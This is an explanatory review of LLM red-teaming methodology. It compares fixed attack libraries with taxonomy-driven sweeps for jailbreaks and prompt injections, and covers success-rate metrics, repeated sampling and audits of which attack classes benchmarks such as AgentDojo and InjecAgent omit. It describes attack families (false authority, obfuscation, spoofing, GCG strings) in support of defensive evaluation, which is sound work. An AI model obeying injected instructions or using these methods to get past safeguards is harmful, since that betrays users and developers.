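# Do fixed attack libraries miss weaknesses that broader, taxonomy-driven safety tests find?

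## What attack libraries, taxonomies and grids are

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means sending inputs that the model should refuse or ignore and counting how often it complies. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes red-teaming as a controlled process that the model's developers typically run.

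Most of the attacks fall under two headings. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys them. (An agent is a model that can act through tools: it sends messages, books flights, runs code.)

A common way to test a model's safety is to keep a list of attacks that worked on earlier models and replay it against each new one. Critics object that developers learn little from a good score about attacks that aren't on the list. Many of them want testers to work instead from a taxonomy, a classification of harms or attacks that testers use to decide what to test and to record what they have tried.

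### The parts of a test

An attacker might try to make an assistant that summarises emails print a fixed phrase instead of the summary. Researchers use deliberately harmless goals like this in real evaluations. StruQ, a training method meant to protect models against prompt injection, came with an evaluation of this type, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up when they attacked it in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

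The query is the attacker's goal, which here is to get the assistant to print the phrase. The assistant is the target model. The attack is a way of presenting the query that is meant to make the target more likely to comply. For example, the attacker might write the email text as if it came from the assistant's administrator. Attacks that work in the same way form an attack family. This one belongs to the false authority family, and other families include role-play and encoding. The judge decides whether the attack succeeded, and here it can be a few lines of code that look for the phrase.

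Judging is rarely that easy. Lin and colleagues note that when a query asks for harmful text, some researchers scan the reply for stock apologies and others have a second language model judge it. Tests of agents can usually check what the agent did. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists five benchmarks (standard test sets that anyone can run), and four of them rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks of the agent's actions or the resulting state of its environment.

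The score that comes out is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a single query *y*, an attack method *g* and a target *f* as

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *x₁* to *x_N* are the test cases that the method generates and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one test case per query, the average over all queries is simply the share of queries on which the attack succeeds.

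Suppose the tester writes 100 goals as innocent as the first and presents each one once as a plain command, once as role-play, once in an encoding and once with false authority, for 400 runs in total. False authority succeeds on 8 goals. Encoding succeeds on 6, including 2 of those 8. The other two attacks never work. The tester can report any of the following from this invented result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
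|---|---|---|
| ASR of false authority | 8 of 100 queries | 8% |
| Mean ASR of the four attacks | 14 of 400 runs | 3.5% |
| Union coverage | 12 of 100 queries fell to at least one attack | 12% |
| Technique coverage | 2 of 4 attacks worked at least once | 50% |

All four figures describe the same target on the same afternoon, and a tester whose library held only role-play attacks would have recorded zero. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) defines union coverage over different settings of one attack, but the same calculation works across attack families. Technique coverage comes from *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It counts the techniques that break the target, so one that works once in a hundred tries counts as much as one that works eighty times.

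Any score should also be reported with the number of attempts allowed. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, against strong prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The measured 63 percent suggests that some scenarios are easy to break while others resist however many times the attacker tries. Damianakis and Psounis write ASR@*k* for the share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts, which at least shows how many attempts were allowed.

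### Three ways of choosing the attacks

A fixed attack library is a set list of known attacks that the tester replays unchanged against every target. One example is AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), it has four simulated settings (banking, Slack, travel and a general workspace), each test pairs a user's legitimate goal with an attacker's goal, and a program checks the outcome. AgentDojo's attack is a template with a slot for the attacker's goal. All five benchmarks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* supply template attacks.

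A taxonomy sweep produces at least one attack for every entry in a taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis sweep PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes, which include obfuscation, social engineering and scenario framing, divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each sub-technique, they give a language model the definition and, where the taxonomy has one, an example, and the model writes one short line that fits the scenario.

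An adaptive attacker, which can be a person or a program, changes its attack in response to the target's behaviour instead of working through a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues describe the common structure as a loop: propose candidates, score the target's responses, keep the promising candidates, update and repeat. They ran the loop with gradient methods (which need access to the model's internals), reinforcement learning, a genetic search and people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

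Researchers can combine these approaches. Damianakis and Psounis's tool, AutoPI, can try a fixed template, sweep the taxonomy and then rework the lines that failed, using a judge's one-sentence diagnosis of each failure. The researcher chooses which phases to run and in what order. Lin and colleagues had already argued that known strategies and automated search complement each other, because searches scale well but often lack variety, while a strategy can direct the search to a region it would otherwise miss.

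A taxonomy can also be applied to a library that already exists. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted 2,521 distinct groups of attacks from 932 papers, arranged them in a taxonomy with 507 end points, and mapped existing benchmarks onto it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) labels the attacks in existing prompt-injection benchmarks along nine dimensions. Sorting a library this way shows where it has gaps but doesn't add attacks to fill them.

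Iyer and colleagues also separate types of attack from methods of generating them. GCG is an optimisation procedure that searches for near-gibberish strings that weaken a model's refusals. They classify the procedure as attack generation and the strings it produces as obfuscation. Similarly, whether a test is fixed or adaptive is separate from whether it is narrow or broad. A fixed library containing one attack from each of the 132 sub-techniques would be very broad. An adaptive attacker that only keeps refining one reliable technique is narrow, whatever its success rate.

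### Breadth of harms and breadth of attacks

In this literature, a test can be called "broad" because its queries cover many kinds of harm or because its attacks cover many ways of presenting the same query. A reader who confuses the two meanings will misread most claims of coverage.

Mazeika and colleagues list breadth among the virtues of HarmBench, by which they mean the range of harms it covers. The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation. It also includes 18 attack methods, which are counted separately. *JailBound* (2026) tabulates both counts for several benchmarks. SafetyBench has 11,435 items but no attack types, so a model could do well on every item without being tested against an attack. In *Attack Atlas*, a guide for practitioners, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) also distinguish diversity of goals from diversity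 of methods and hold that a practitioner needs both.

The taxonomies divide along the same line. Lin and colleagues describe a classification of risks with 61 specific harm types and, elsewhere in their survey, set out their own classification of attack strategies, based on which of the model's abilities each strategy exploits. Neither classification can replace the other. Attacks on agents can also be classified by delivery, since the same sentence can reach an agent through an email or a web page. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out both delivery and goal. Iyer and colleagues base their audit on a matrix that crosses four kinds of target, such as hijacking tools or disrupting the service, with six kinds of defence that an attack gets around. Each combination in a grid or taxonomy, such as one harm category with one attack family, is a cell, and "80 percent coverage" in two tests may refer to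 quite different cells.

A grid evaluation covers both kinds of breadth by pairing every query with every attack and recording each result. One experiment by Maple and colleagues ran 100 queries under each of 36 settings of a single attack, producing 3,600 outputs per model. Larger grids need many more runs. AgentDojo has 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal, so trying each of the 132 sub-techniques once on every pair would take 125,268 runs of the agent for one target. Damianakis and Psounis reduce the number of runs by stopping at the first success on each pair, and their basic sweep took about 91,000. Stopping early means the sweep is not a full grid, because it doesn't show whether the remaining techniques would also have worked on that pair.

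### Why fixed sets remain attractive

The first large red-teaming exercises were manual, with developers hiring or inviting people to attack a model before its release. Mazeika and colleagues object that this scales poorly. Automated attack generation began in 2022 with work by Perez and colleagues, and by the start of 2024 there were at least nine evaluation set-ups, whose results were not comparable. HarmBench addressed this by running 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under one procedure. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits it with a clear threat model and reproducible scoring. More attack generators and adaptive attackers have appeared since, but in late 2025 Nasr and colleagues criticised the reuse of fixed sets of known attacks, which they described as still common.

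The effort and expense of creating new attacks explain much of this. Replaying a stored attack takes one run, whereas GCG, at its usual settings, queries the target 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to optimise one short string. Skilled people often do better than the algorithms, but large-scale human testing is expensive and, as Nasr and colleagues remark, testers vary in skill.

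A fixed set is also repeatable, provided that the tester keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length allowed for the target's reply can shift the ASR by up to 30 percent under older scoring methods, and they fixed it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When such details are held constant, a change in the score points to a change in the model. This makes a replayed set well suited to catching a decline from one model to the next. For example, VentureBeat reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 for robustness to known attacks on its connectors to outside services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking.

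Identical tests also make it easier to compare developers. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tests 13 models from six providers on the same suites. Schneier on Security, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), quotes a comparison in which attackers succeed within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Adaptive testing makes comparisons somewhat less reliable, because the score depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's weakness. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences, warn that their results can't necessarily be used to rank them. For this reason, Damianakis and Psounis use the same attacking model against every target.

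Rawat and colleagues argue that a tester with a limited budget should begin with what is likely or severe, because real attackers favour what is simple and cheap, and testing every combination of attack and harm is impractical. They also warn that many attacks in ready-made sets were tailored to particular models and can give false comfort about others. Damianakis and Psounis quote a similar warning from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5: "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

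The disagreement is about what a low score on a fixed set of attacks shows. One way to measure what the set misses is to run it and a wider collection of attacks against the same target, with the same queries and judge. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of queries on which each succeeds. If the gap is large, its cause matters as much as its size. A gap caused by attack families that the library lacked would count in favour of a taxonomy. But the same gap could arise without a taxonomy, from extra attempts with the old families, an attacker that learned from its failures, or a judge that wrongly marks failures as successes.

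## Why a narrow test should understate vulnerability: the argument in theory

Critics of fixed attack libraries argue from the worst case. If the target's greatest weakness lies outside the library, the target will score better than it should. The mathematics is simple, but how much this matters in practice depends on whether different attacks succeed on different queries, which is much harder to establish.

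### The weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis group related attack techniques into classes. For a target *f* and a class *c*, they write *R_c*(*f*) for the target's survival rate: the share of scenarios in which it holds out against a best-effort attacker who may use only that class. They treat robustness as a worst-case property, because a single working technique is enough to break the target. What matters is then the lowest survival rate across the full set of classes, *C*. A tester who tries only a subset, *S*, finds the lowest rate within that subset, and

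min over *c* in *S* of *R_c*(*f*) ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R_c*(*f*)

Every class in *S* also belongs to *C*, so the minimum over *C* is equal to or lower than the minimum over *S*. The two minimums are equal only if *S* contains the class that the target resists least, or one that ties with it.

An invented target might survive role-play in 95 percent of scenarios, encoding in 90 percent and false authority in 60 percent. A library of only role-play and encoding attacks would give a figure of 90 percent. Adding more role-play attacks would not bring that figure any closer to the 60 percent for false authority.

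Presenting a goal differently can make a difference this large or larger. Damianakis and Psounis cite Rahman and Kim (2026), who recast a single data-leaking attack on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and raised its success rate from 0 to as much as 100 percent.

They also cite Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which includes results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model survived a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios at 150 attempts, but in only 36 percent of the same scenarios when the attacker had to use turn injection, a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. This is a slightly odd illustration of the inequality, because the general attacker was presumably free to use turn injection too, and a true best-effort attacker would have done at least as well without the restriction. The 24-point difference suggests that the general attacker searched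 poorly and didn't make enough use of a productive technique it had available.

The same problem affects any attempt to measure *R_c*. The definition assumes the best possible attacker, but a tester can use only the attacker available, so a class may look harmless because the tester attacked it badly. Damianakis and Psounis call worst-class survival an illustration and instead report technique coverage in their own experiments.

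### From classes to queries

The inequality covers one class at a time, but a real attacker can switch classes between queries. Suppose four attacks, A to D, are each run once on the same ten queries, and the library contains only A and B.

| Attack | Queries it breaks | ASR alone | Union coverage when added to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 40% | already in the library |
| B | 1–5 | 50% | already in the library |
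| C | 8–9 | 20% | 70% |
| D | 2–5 | 40% | 50% |

A and B together break queries 1 to 5, so the library's union coverage is 50 percent. Adding C raises it to 70 percent. D breaks twice as many queries as C, but adding it changes nothing because the library already breaks all of D's queries. A developer who chose the next attack by its ASR would therefore choose D over C, even though C adds more coverage. An attack's contribution is the share of queries that it breaks and the library doesn't, which can't exceed its own ASR.

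If each attack counts as a class, the worst-class figure does not show this gap. B is the most effective single attack, so the lowest survival rate is 50 percent with or without C. The library already contains the weakest class, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. But an attacker with all four attacks would break seven queries instead of five. Union coverage therefore better measures what an attacker with a free choice of attacks can do.

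Adding an attack to a test, even a poor one, can never reduce the union of weaknesses it finds. A broader test therefore finds at least as much as a narrow one by definition, and evidence can only bear on the size of the gain.

ASRs alone don't show how many more queries a set of attacks would break than the best single attack. Two attacks with ASRs of 40 and 50 percent would together break 50 percent of queries if the stronger attack also broke every query the weaker one did. They would break 90 percent if their successes never overlapped, and 70 percent if the two were statistically independent. A tester needs the results for each query to know how much the successes overlap. Maple and colleagues varied the settings of one attack at a time and found that the share of queries broken by at least one setting was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single setting,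 so a gap that large evidently doesn't require new attack families.

### More attacks or more attempts

A broader test usually makes more attempts as well, and extra attempts raise the score by themselves. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can meet a refusal once and compliance the next time. If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

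1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

An attack with a 20 percent chance of success per try has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries. Suppose a tester replaces one such attack with five different ones, and the share of broken queries rises from 20 to 60 percent. Five runs of the original attack would probably have done better, so the rise may reflect the extra tries rather than the variety of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that even a 1 percent chance per try becomes about 60 percent over 90 tries.

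Simply repeating a request also does surprisingly well in experiments. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta. They sampled 50 replies to each request, with the model set to produce highly random output. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88 percent with about the same number of tries.

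The two comparisons used different judges, so the remaining five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests were also fairly innocent (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), so 83 percent is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. But the jailbreaks used the same requests. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a new attack scored on the best of many tries should have to beat repeated sampling of the plain request.

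Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, sending each request once never succeeded, but sending it a hundred times succeeded for half of the requests, according to a judge that scores how specific and convincing each answer is. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, however. The best of the eight jailbreaks they tested on the model succeeded for 30 percent of the requests, with far fewer responses per request.

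The eight jailbreaks together could have broken anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, depending on how much their successes overlapped, so this doesn't show that repetition beats breadth. But it does show why Nguyen and colleagues ask for matched response budgets. On another model, Vicuna, a rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points. When they gave the fictional-scenario attack more responses and cut back the rewriting attack's search, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

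The retry formula ignores differences between queries. An attack that always works on two queries out of ten and never works on the other eight has an average success rate of 20 percent on the first try and still 20 percent after five. For any given average, variation between queries makes retrying less effective, so 67 percent is the most that five independent tries could be expected to reach. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a hundred attempts achieved much less than the formula predicts, which fits this pattern.

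Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the variation directly. They assume that each query has its own chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The expected share of queries broken within *N* tries is then approximately

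1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] · *N*^(−*α*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The parameter *α* controls how fast the share rises with more tries. When *α* is small, many queries have a chance close to zero and the rise is slow. With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 1.6, for example, the average chance per try is again 20 percent, but the exact version of the formula gives 46 percent after five tries instead of 67.

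Feng and colleagues used the model to forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per query. Its forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, another older OpenAI model, one attack ranked below another at a single try but above it at 15. A library chosen by single-try results may therefore contain the wrong attacks for testing against an adversary who tries many times.

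Small variations in a prompt succeed more often than exact repeats. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random, superficial changes to the text of 159 harmful requests. With 500 tries per request, the varied prompts succeeded 3.5 times as often as plain repeats on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as often on GPT-4o. These changes all belong to one attack family, so a taxonomy-driven test that beats 500 exact repeats may owe its lead to varied wording. It would be fairer to compare it with 500 variations on the library's existing attacks.

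### Whether attack families fail on different queries

Feng and colleagues' model can also be used to state what the case for breadth assumes. If an attack with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 1.6 fails ten times on a query, those failures are evidence that the query is hard, and the expected chance of success on the next try falls from 20 percent to *α*/(*α* + *β* + 10), or 3.3 percent.

The tester could instead switch to an attack from another family that also averages 20 percent. If the queries that resist the old attack are no harder than the rest for the new one, its first try has a 20 percent chance of success, six times the chance of another try with the old attack. But if each query is exactly as hard for both attacks, the new attack's chance is also 3.3 percent, so switching gains nothing. Adding attack families therefore helps to the extent that they fail on different queries. The usual reason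 to expect this is that families work by different mechanisms, so a defence that stops one does not stop another.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested whether different attack methods work through different mechanisms in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. When tested on the same attack methods they were trained on, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two.

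Next they took the ten most successful methods and trained probes on nine at a time, holding out the tenth. If all jailbreaks worked by the same detectable mechanism, a probe trained on nine methods should recognise success with the tenth, but the probes mostly failed to do so. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70 percent, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with no explicit safety training, where the probes transferred consistently better.

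Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. It counts against earlier suggestions of a universal mechanism, which drew on findings such as that of Arditi and colleagues, who identified a single direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusal. But Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a shared mechanism could exist in a form that their probes can't detect. The drop in accuracy could also have a simpler explanation. Success rates differed greatly between methods (on the Mistral model the median was 26 percent and the highest over 90), so a probe could score well on familiar methods partly by detecting which method was used. That wouldn't help with a new method, whatever the underlying mechanisms were.

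Later work approaches the question through training. If two attack families shared a mechanism, training a model to resist one should help it resist the other. Damianakis and Psounis cite a prompt injection study by L. He and colleagues (2026), who added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unseen attack family rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent, so the narrow training didn't protect the model against that family and may have made it slightly more vulnerable. For jailbreaks, they cite Dabas and colleagues (2026), who kept the amount of training data fixed and found that including a wider range of attack skills improved resistance to unseen attacks.

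SecAlign, a training method for resisting prompt injection, is a partial counterexample. Its developers trained on two simple types of attack and reported resistance to stronger attacks that the model hadn't seen. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor. Different types of attack seem to have something in common, though not enough for a developer to rely on.

The conjecture behind PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use, goes further than any of this evidence. It holds that successful injections lie in regions, one for each technique, with gaps between them that small edits rarely cross. If that were right, a tester who only refined one attack would seldom reach another technique's region, and testing techniques from across the taxonomy would be the obvious remedy. Damianakis and Psounis say the conjecture guided their design, but that nobody has yet worked out how to define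 the regions properly.

Even solid proof that attacks work through distinct mechanisms wouldn't settle the size of the gap, because two attacks could exploit unrelated weaknesses and still break only the queries that the model was least reluctant to answer. Hughes and colleagues found some sign that difficulty depends partly on the query. They ranked queries by the number of tries needed to break them, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. They compared models under one attack, not attacks on one model, so this is only a hint. If difficulty carries over between attack families as it does between models, a new family will mostly break queries that the old ones had already broken, like attack D in the ten-query example.

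Two wordings of the same trick may also break different queries by luck, which enlarges the combined set of broken queries without adding a new mechanism. For predicting the size of a gap, a record of which queries each attack family breaks is more useful than a theory of why they break. The theory matters more for repairs, because a new mechanism gives developers something new to fix even if it breaks only queries that other attacks had already broken.

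### When a narrow test is enough

The worst-case argument concerns an attacker who can choose any method, but many testers have a different question. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest starting from a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker is likely to have, and under what conditions the attacker works. A success rate then estimates a defined quantity, and the tester can ask whether the test measures it.

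To measure an average, a tester needs a representative sample, which may well be narrow. A company might want to know how often its customers' attacks succeed. It could replay 1,000 attacks drawn at random from its records and find that 50 succeed. Its estimate would be 5 percent, give or take about 1.4 points, whether or not the sample included the class of attack the system is weakest against. A taxonomy sweep would answer this question badly, since it gives a technique that nobody uses the same weight as one that customers use every day. Damianakis and Psounis say that their figures, which assume an unusually well-informed and persistent attacker, don't estimate the risk in real use.

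A replayed set is also enough to track one model over time, though the trend applies only to the attacks in the set. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that users pasted in. A developer who tracked only injections in tool results could have seen steady progress.

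Testing for one known threat calls for even less breadth. A developer who has just fixed a particular weakness needs to know only whether that attack still works, but has to try it repeatedly to find out. When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had already succeeded once, the prompts worked again between 15 and 46 percent of the time, depending on the model. At 15 percent, a single replay would fail 85 percent of the time even if the fix had done nothing. The developer would need 19 failures in a row before the chance of seeing them on an unrepaired model dropped below 5 percent.

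Lastly, a narrow test is enough when the model fails it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming is meant to show that a weakness exists rather than to measure a rate, and one real success shows that. The same goes for a release threshold. If a developer won't release a model that fails on more than 5 percent of queries, and a sound judge finds that the library already breaks 50 percent, a broader test can't change the decision, because adding attacks never lowers the share of queries that at least one attack breaks.

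## Audits of what published test sets contain

A researcher can check how narrow the published test sets are without attacking any model, by sorting their attacks into a taxonomy and finding the categories that stay empty. Three audits from 2026 did this with three different taxonomies, and all found large gaps. These gaps show which kinds of attack the test sets leave out, but not whether a target would resist them.

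### What attackers want and which defences they get past

Iyer and colleagues carried out the broadest of the three audits, covering both jailbreaks and prompt injections. They took their 932 papers from a public database of research on attacking language models and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the named attacks in each. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 groups, partly by matching different names for the same attack. GCG alone appears under 29 names in 376 papers, so a library with a long list of attack names may hold far fewer distinct attacks.

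They then sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves. Attacks for 401 of the leaves came from the papers. The researchers added the remaining 106 leaves from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

The benchmark audit places every leaf of the taxonomy in a matrix. The four rows are the attacker's possible targets, adapted from STRIDE, a standard scheme for listing threats to software. The six columns group attacks by the defence they get past. For example, an obfuscation attack would fail against a model that could decode every form of text, and an indirect injection would fail against one that always told outside data apart from instructions. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound, and attacks on model internals interfere with the model's workings.

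The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. Letters mark the cells that each benchmark tests: H for HarmBench, A for AgentDojo, and I for InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injections against agents with tools. An asterisk means the benchmark has only a few methods of that kind.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
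| Bypassing safety training | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks fill at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25 percent, and only 4 if asterisked cells don't count. Weighting each cell by its number of leaves raises their coverage to about 80 percent. Iyer and colleagues also mapped three more jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which filled no additional cells. None of the six benchmarks includes service disruption or attacks on model internals.

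Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells, but in the paper's own tables InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells, and an appendix lists both as fully covering each. The claim is true only between HarmBench and these two agent benchmarks.

The other oddity is that the cell for extracting information by indirect injection contains no leaves. An appendix explains this as a gap in the literature, but both agent benchmarks test such attacks, and 544 of InjecAgent's cases are attempts to steal data. The zero seems to reflect how Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks rather than a lack of published ones. They gave each leaf a single cell, but they placed the agent benchmarks by mechanism and goal because those attacks didn't match individual leaves. Neither error changes the count of 6 out of 24, but both are reasons to treat the numbers in individual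 cells as rough.

The validation figures also show that the finding about the empty bottom row is more reliable than any finding about a single cell. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the original row to 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 attacks and the original cell to 80.5 percent. When two experts classified 115 attacks independently, they chose the same cell for 86 percent and the same leaf for 70 percent. Human reviewers judged 92 percent of the 200 sampled classifications correct, but they applied different standards. One accepted 92 percent of the labels and the other accepted 72 percent, usually rejecting a label because a more specific leaf was needed.

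Iyer and colleagues also read 13 papers themselves and found that Gemini had identified 76 of the 85 attacks described in them. The database held only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the taxonomy already had categories for the techniques in the other 18.

These checks all concern how the attacks were sorted. The 25 percent figure comes from a separate step, in which the researchers placed the benchmarks on the matrix by reading their documentation. All four researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems and stands to gain if buyers believe that public tests leave gaps. They have released the taxonomy and the mappings, so outsiders can check the placement.

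The audit can overstate coverage because a benchmark can get full credit for a cell while leaving most of it untested. The taxonomy has 125 leaves for obfuscation against safety training, but HarmBench gets full credit for that cell with about ten methods, and AdvBench gets it with GCG alone. Most of HarmBench's methods are automated searches for strings or prompts that weaken refusals, so they leave out most of the encodings and disguises that other researchers have tried.

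The bottom row is empty partly because of how attacks are judged. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving correct answers, and another that made services up to 100 times slower. A judge that looks only for harmful content would record both as failed attacks. To fill this row, a tester would have to measure running time and cost as well as add attacks.

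For model internals, they compare two published results on AdvBench requests. GCG succeeded on 69 percent, and an attack that suppresses refusals by altering the model's output probabilities succeeded on 96 percent. If both results used the same model and judge, GCG failed and the second attack succeeded on at least 27 percent of the requests. But most attacks in this column need access that customers of a hosted chatbot don't have. A developer could reasonably leave many of them out, but only if it never releases the model's weights.

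### How attackers word an injection

InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells, but PIAtlas, which sorts injections by their wording, clearly separates them. A developer who looked only at the cells might conclude that one of the test sets is redundant.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) derives PIAtlas from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its context. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation and chooses the form of its response. An attacker can interfere with any of these six decisions without changing the request, and PIAtlas has one class for each decision. Each class contains narrower techniques, which AutoPI sweeps through.

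They merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack texts and labelled 8,663 of them to see which classes the existing tests use. Of the labelled texts, 4,663 are templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended, simulated email assistant and could revise their attacks as they went. A text can belong to several classes, so the columns below add up to more than 100 percent.

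| Class | What the attacker changes | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | All 13 benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 20% | 94% | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | 0% | 8% | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 0% | 89% | 29% | 67% |
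| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 0% | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 1% | 0% | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if it appears in at least 5 percent of a benchmark's templates. By that rule, InjecAgent covers two classes and AgentDojo covers four. They also looked at two other agent benchmarks that developers of defences often use. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers two classes and AgentDyn covers four. None of the four benchmarks contains any scenario framing. A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its breadth. ASB's 2,000 templates, for example, consist of the same 400 tool names in a few standard wrappers.

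BrowseSafe, a collection of injections aimed at browser agents, covers five classes, so the range of two to four does not hold for every agent test. The counts can also depend on very few items. Only three of AgentDojo's 36 templates use obfuscation, and without them it would cover three classes instead of four.

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed closely, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Damianakis helped design the taxonomy, so the result doesn't show that an outsider would apply it the same way.

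Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier classification schemes and found that none of the schemes' 1,488 categories needed a seventh class. This is limited support for the six classes, because very few attacks could fail to fit them. Every injection gives some instruction, and the labelling rules put any text that matches no other class under instruction manipulation.

The competition column shows what people tried against a defended system. They used obfuscation in 69 percent of the sampled attacks, compared with 5 percent in the benchmarks. Structural spoofing and social engineering were each more than twice as common as in the benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour the classes that benchmarks neglect.

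That conclusion holds for obfuscation but needs qualifying for the other attack classes. AgentDojo already uses spoofing and social engineering more often than the competitors did. Scenario framing, which the four agent benchmarks omit, was the class the competitors used least. A developer who filled AgentDojo's gaps in the order attackers seem to prioritize them would add obfuscation first and scenario framing last.

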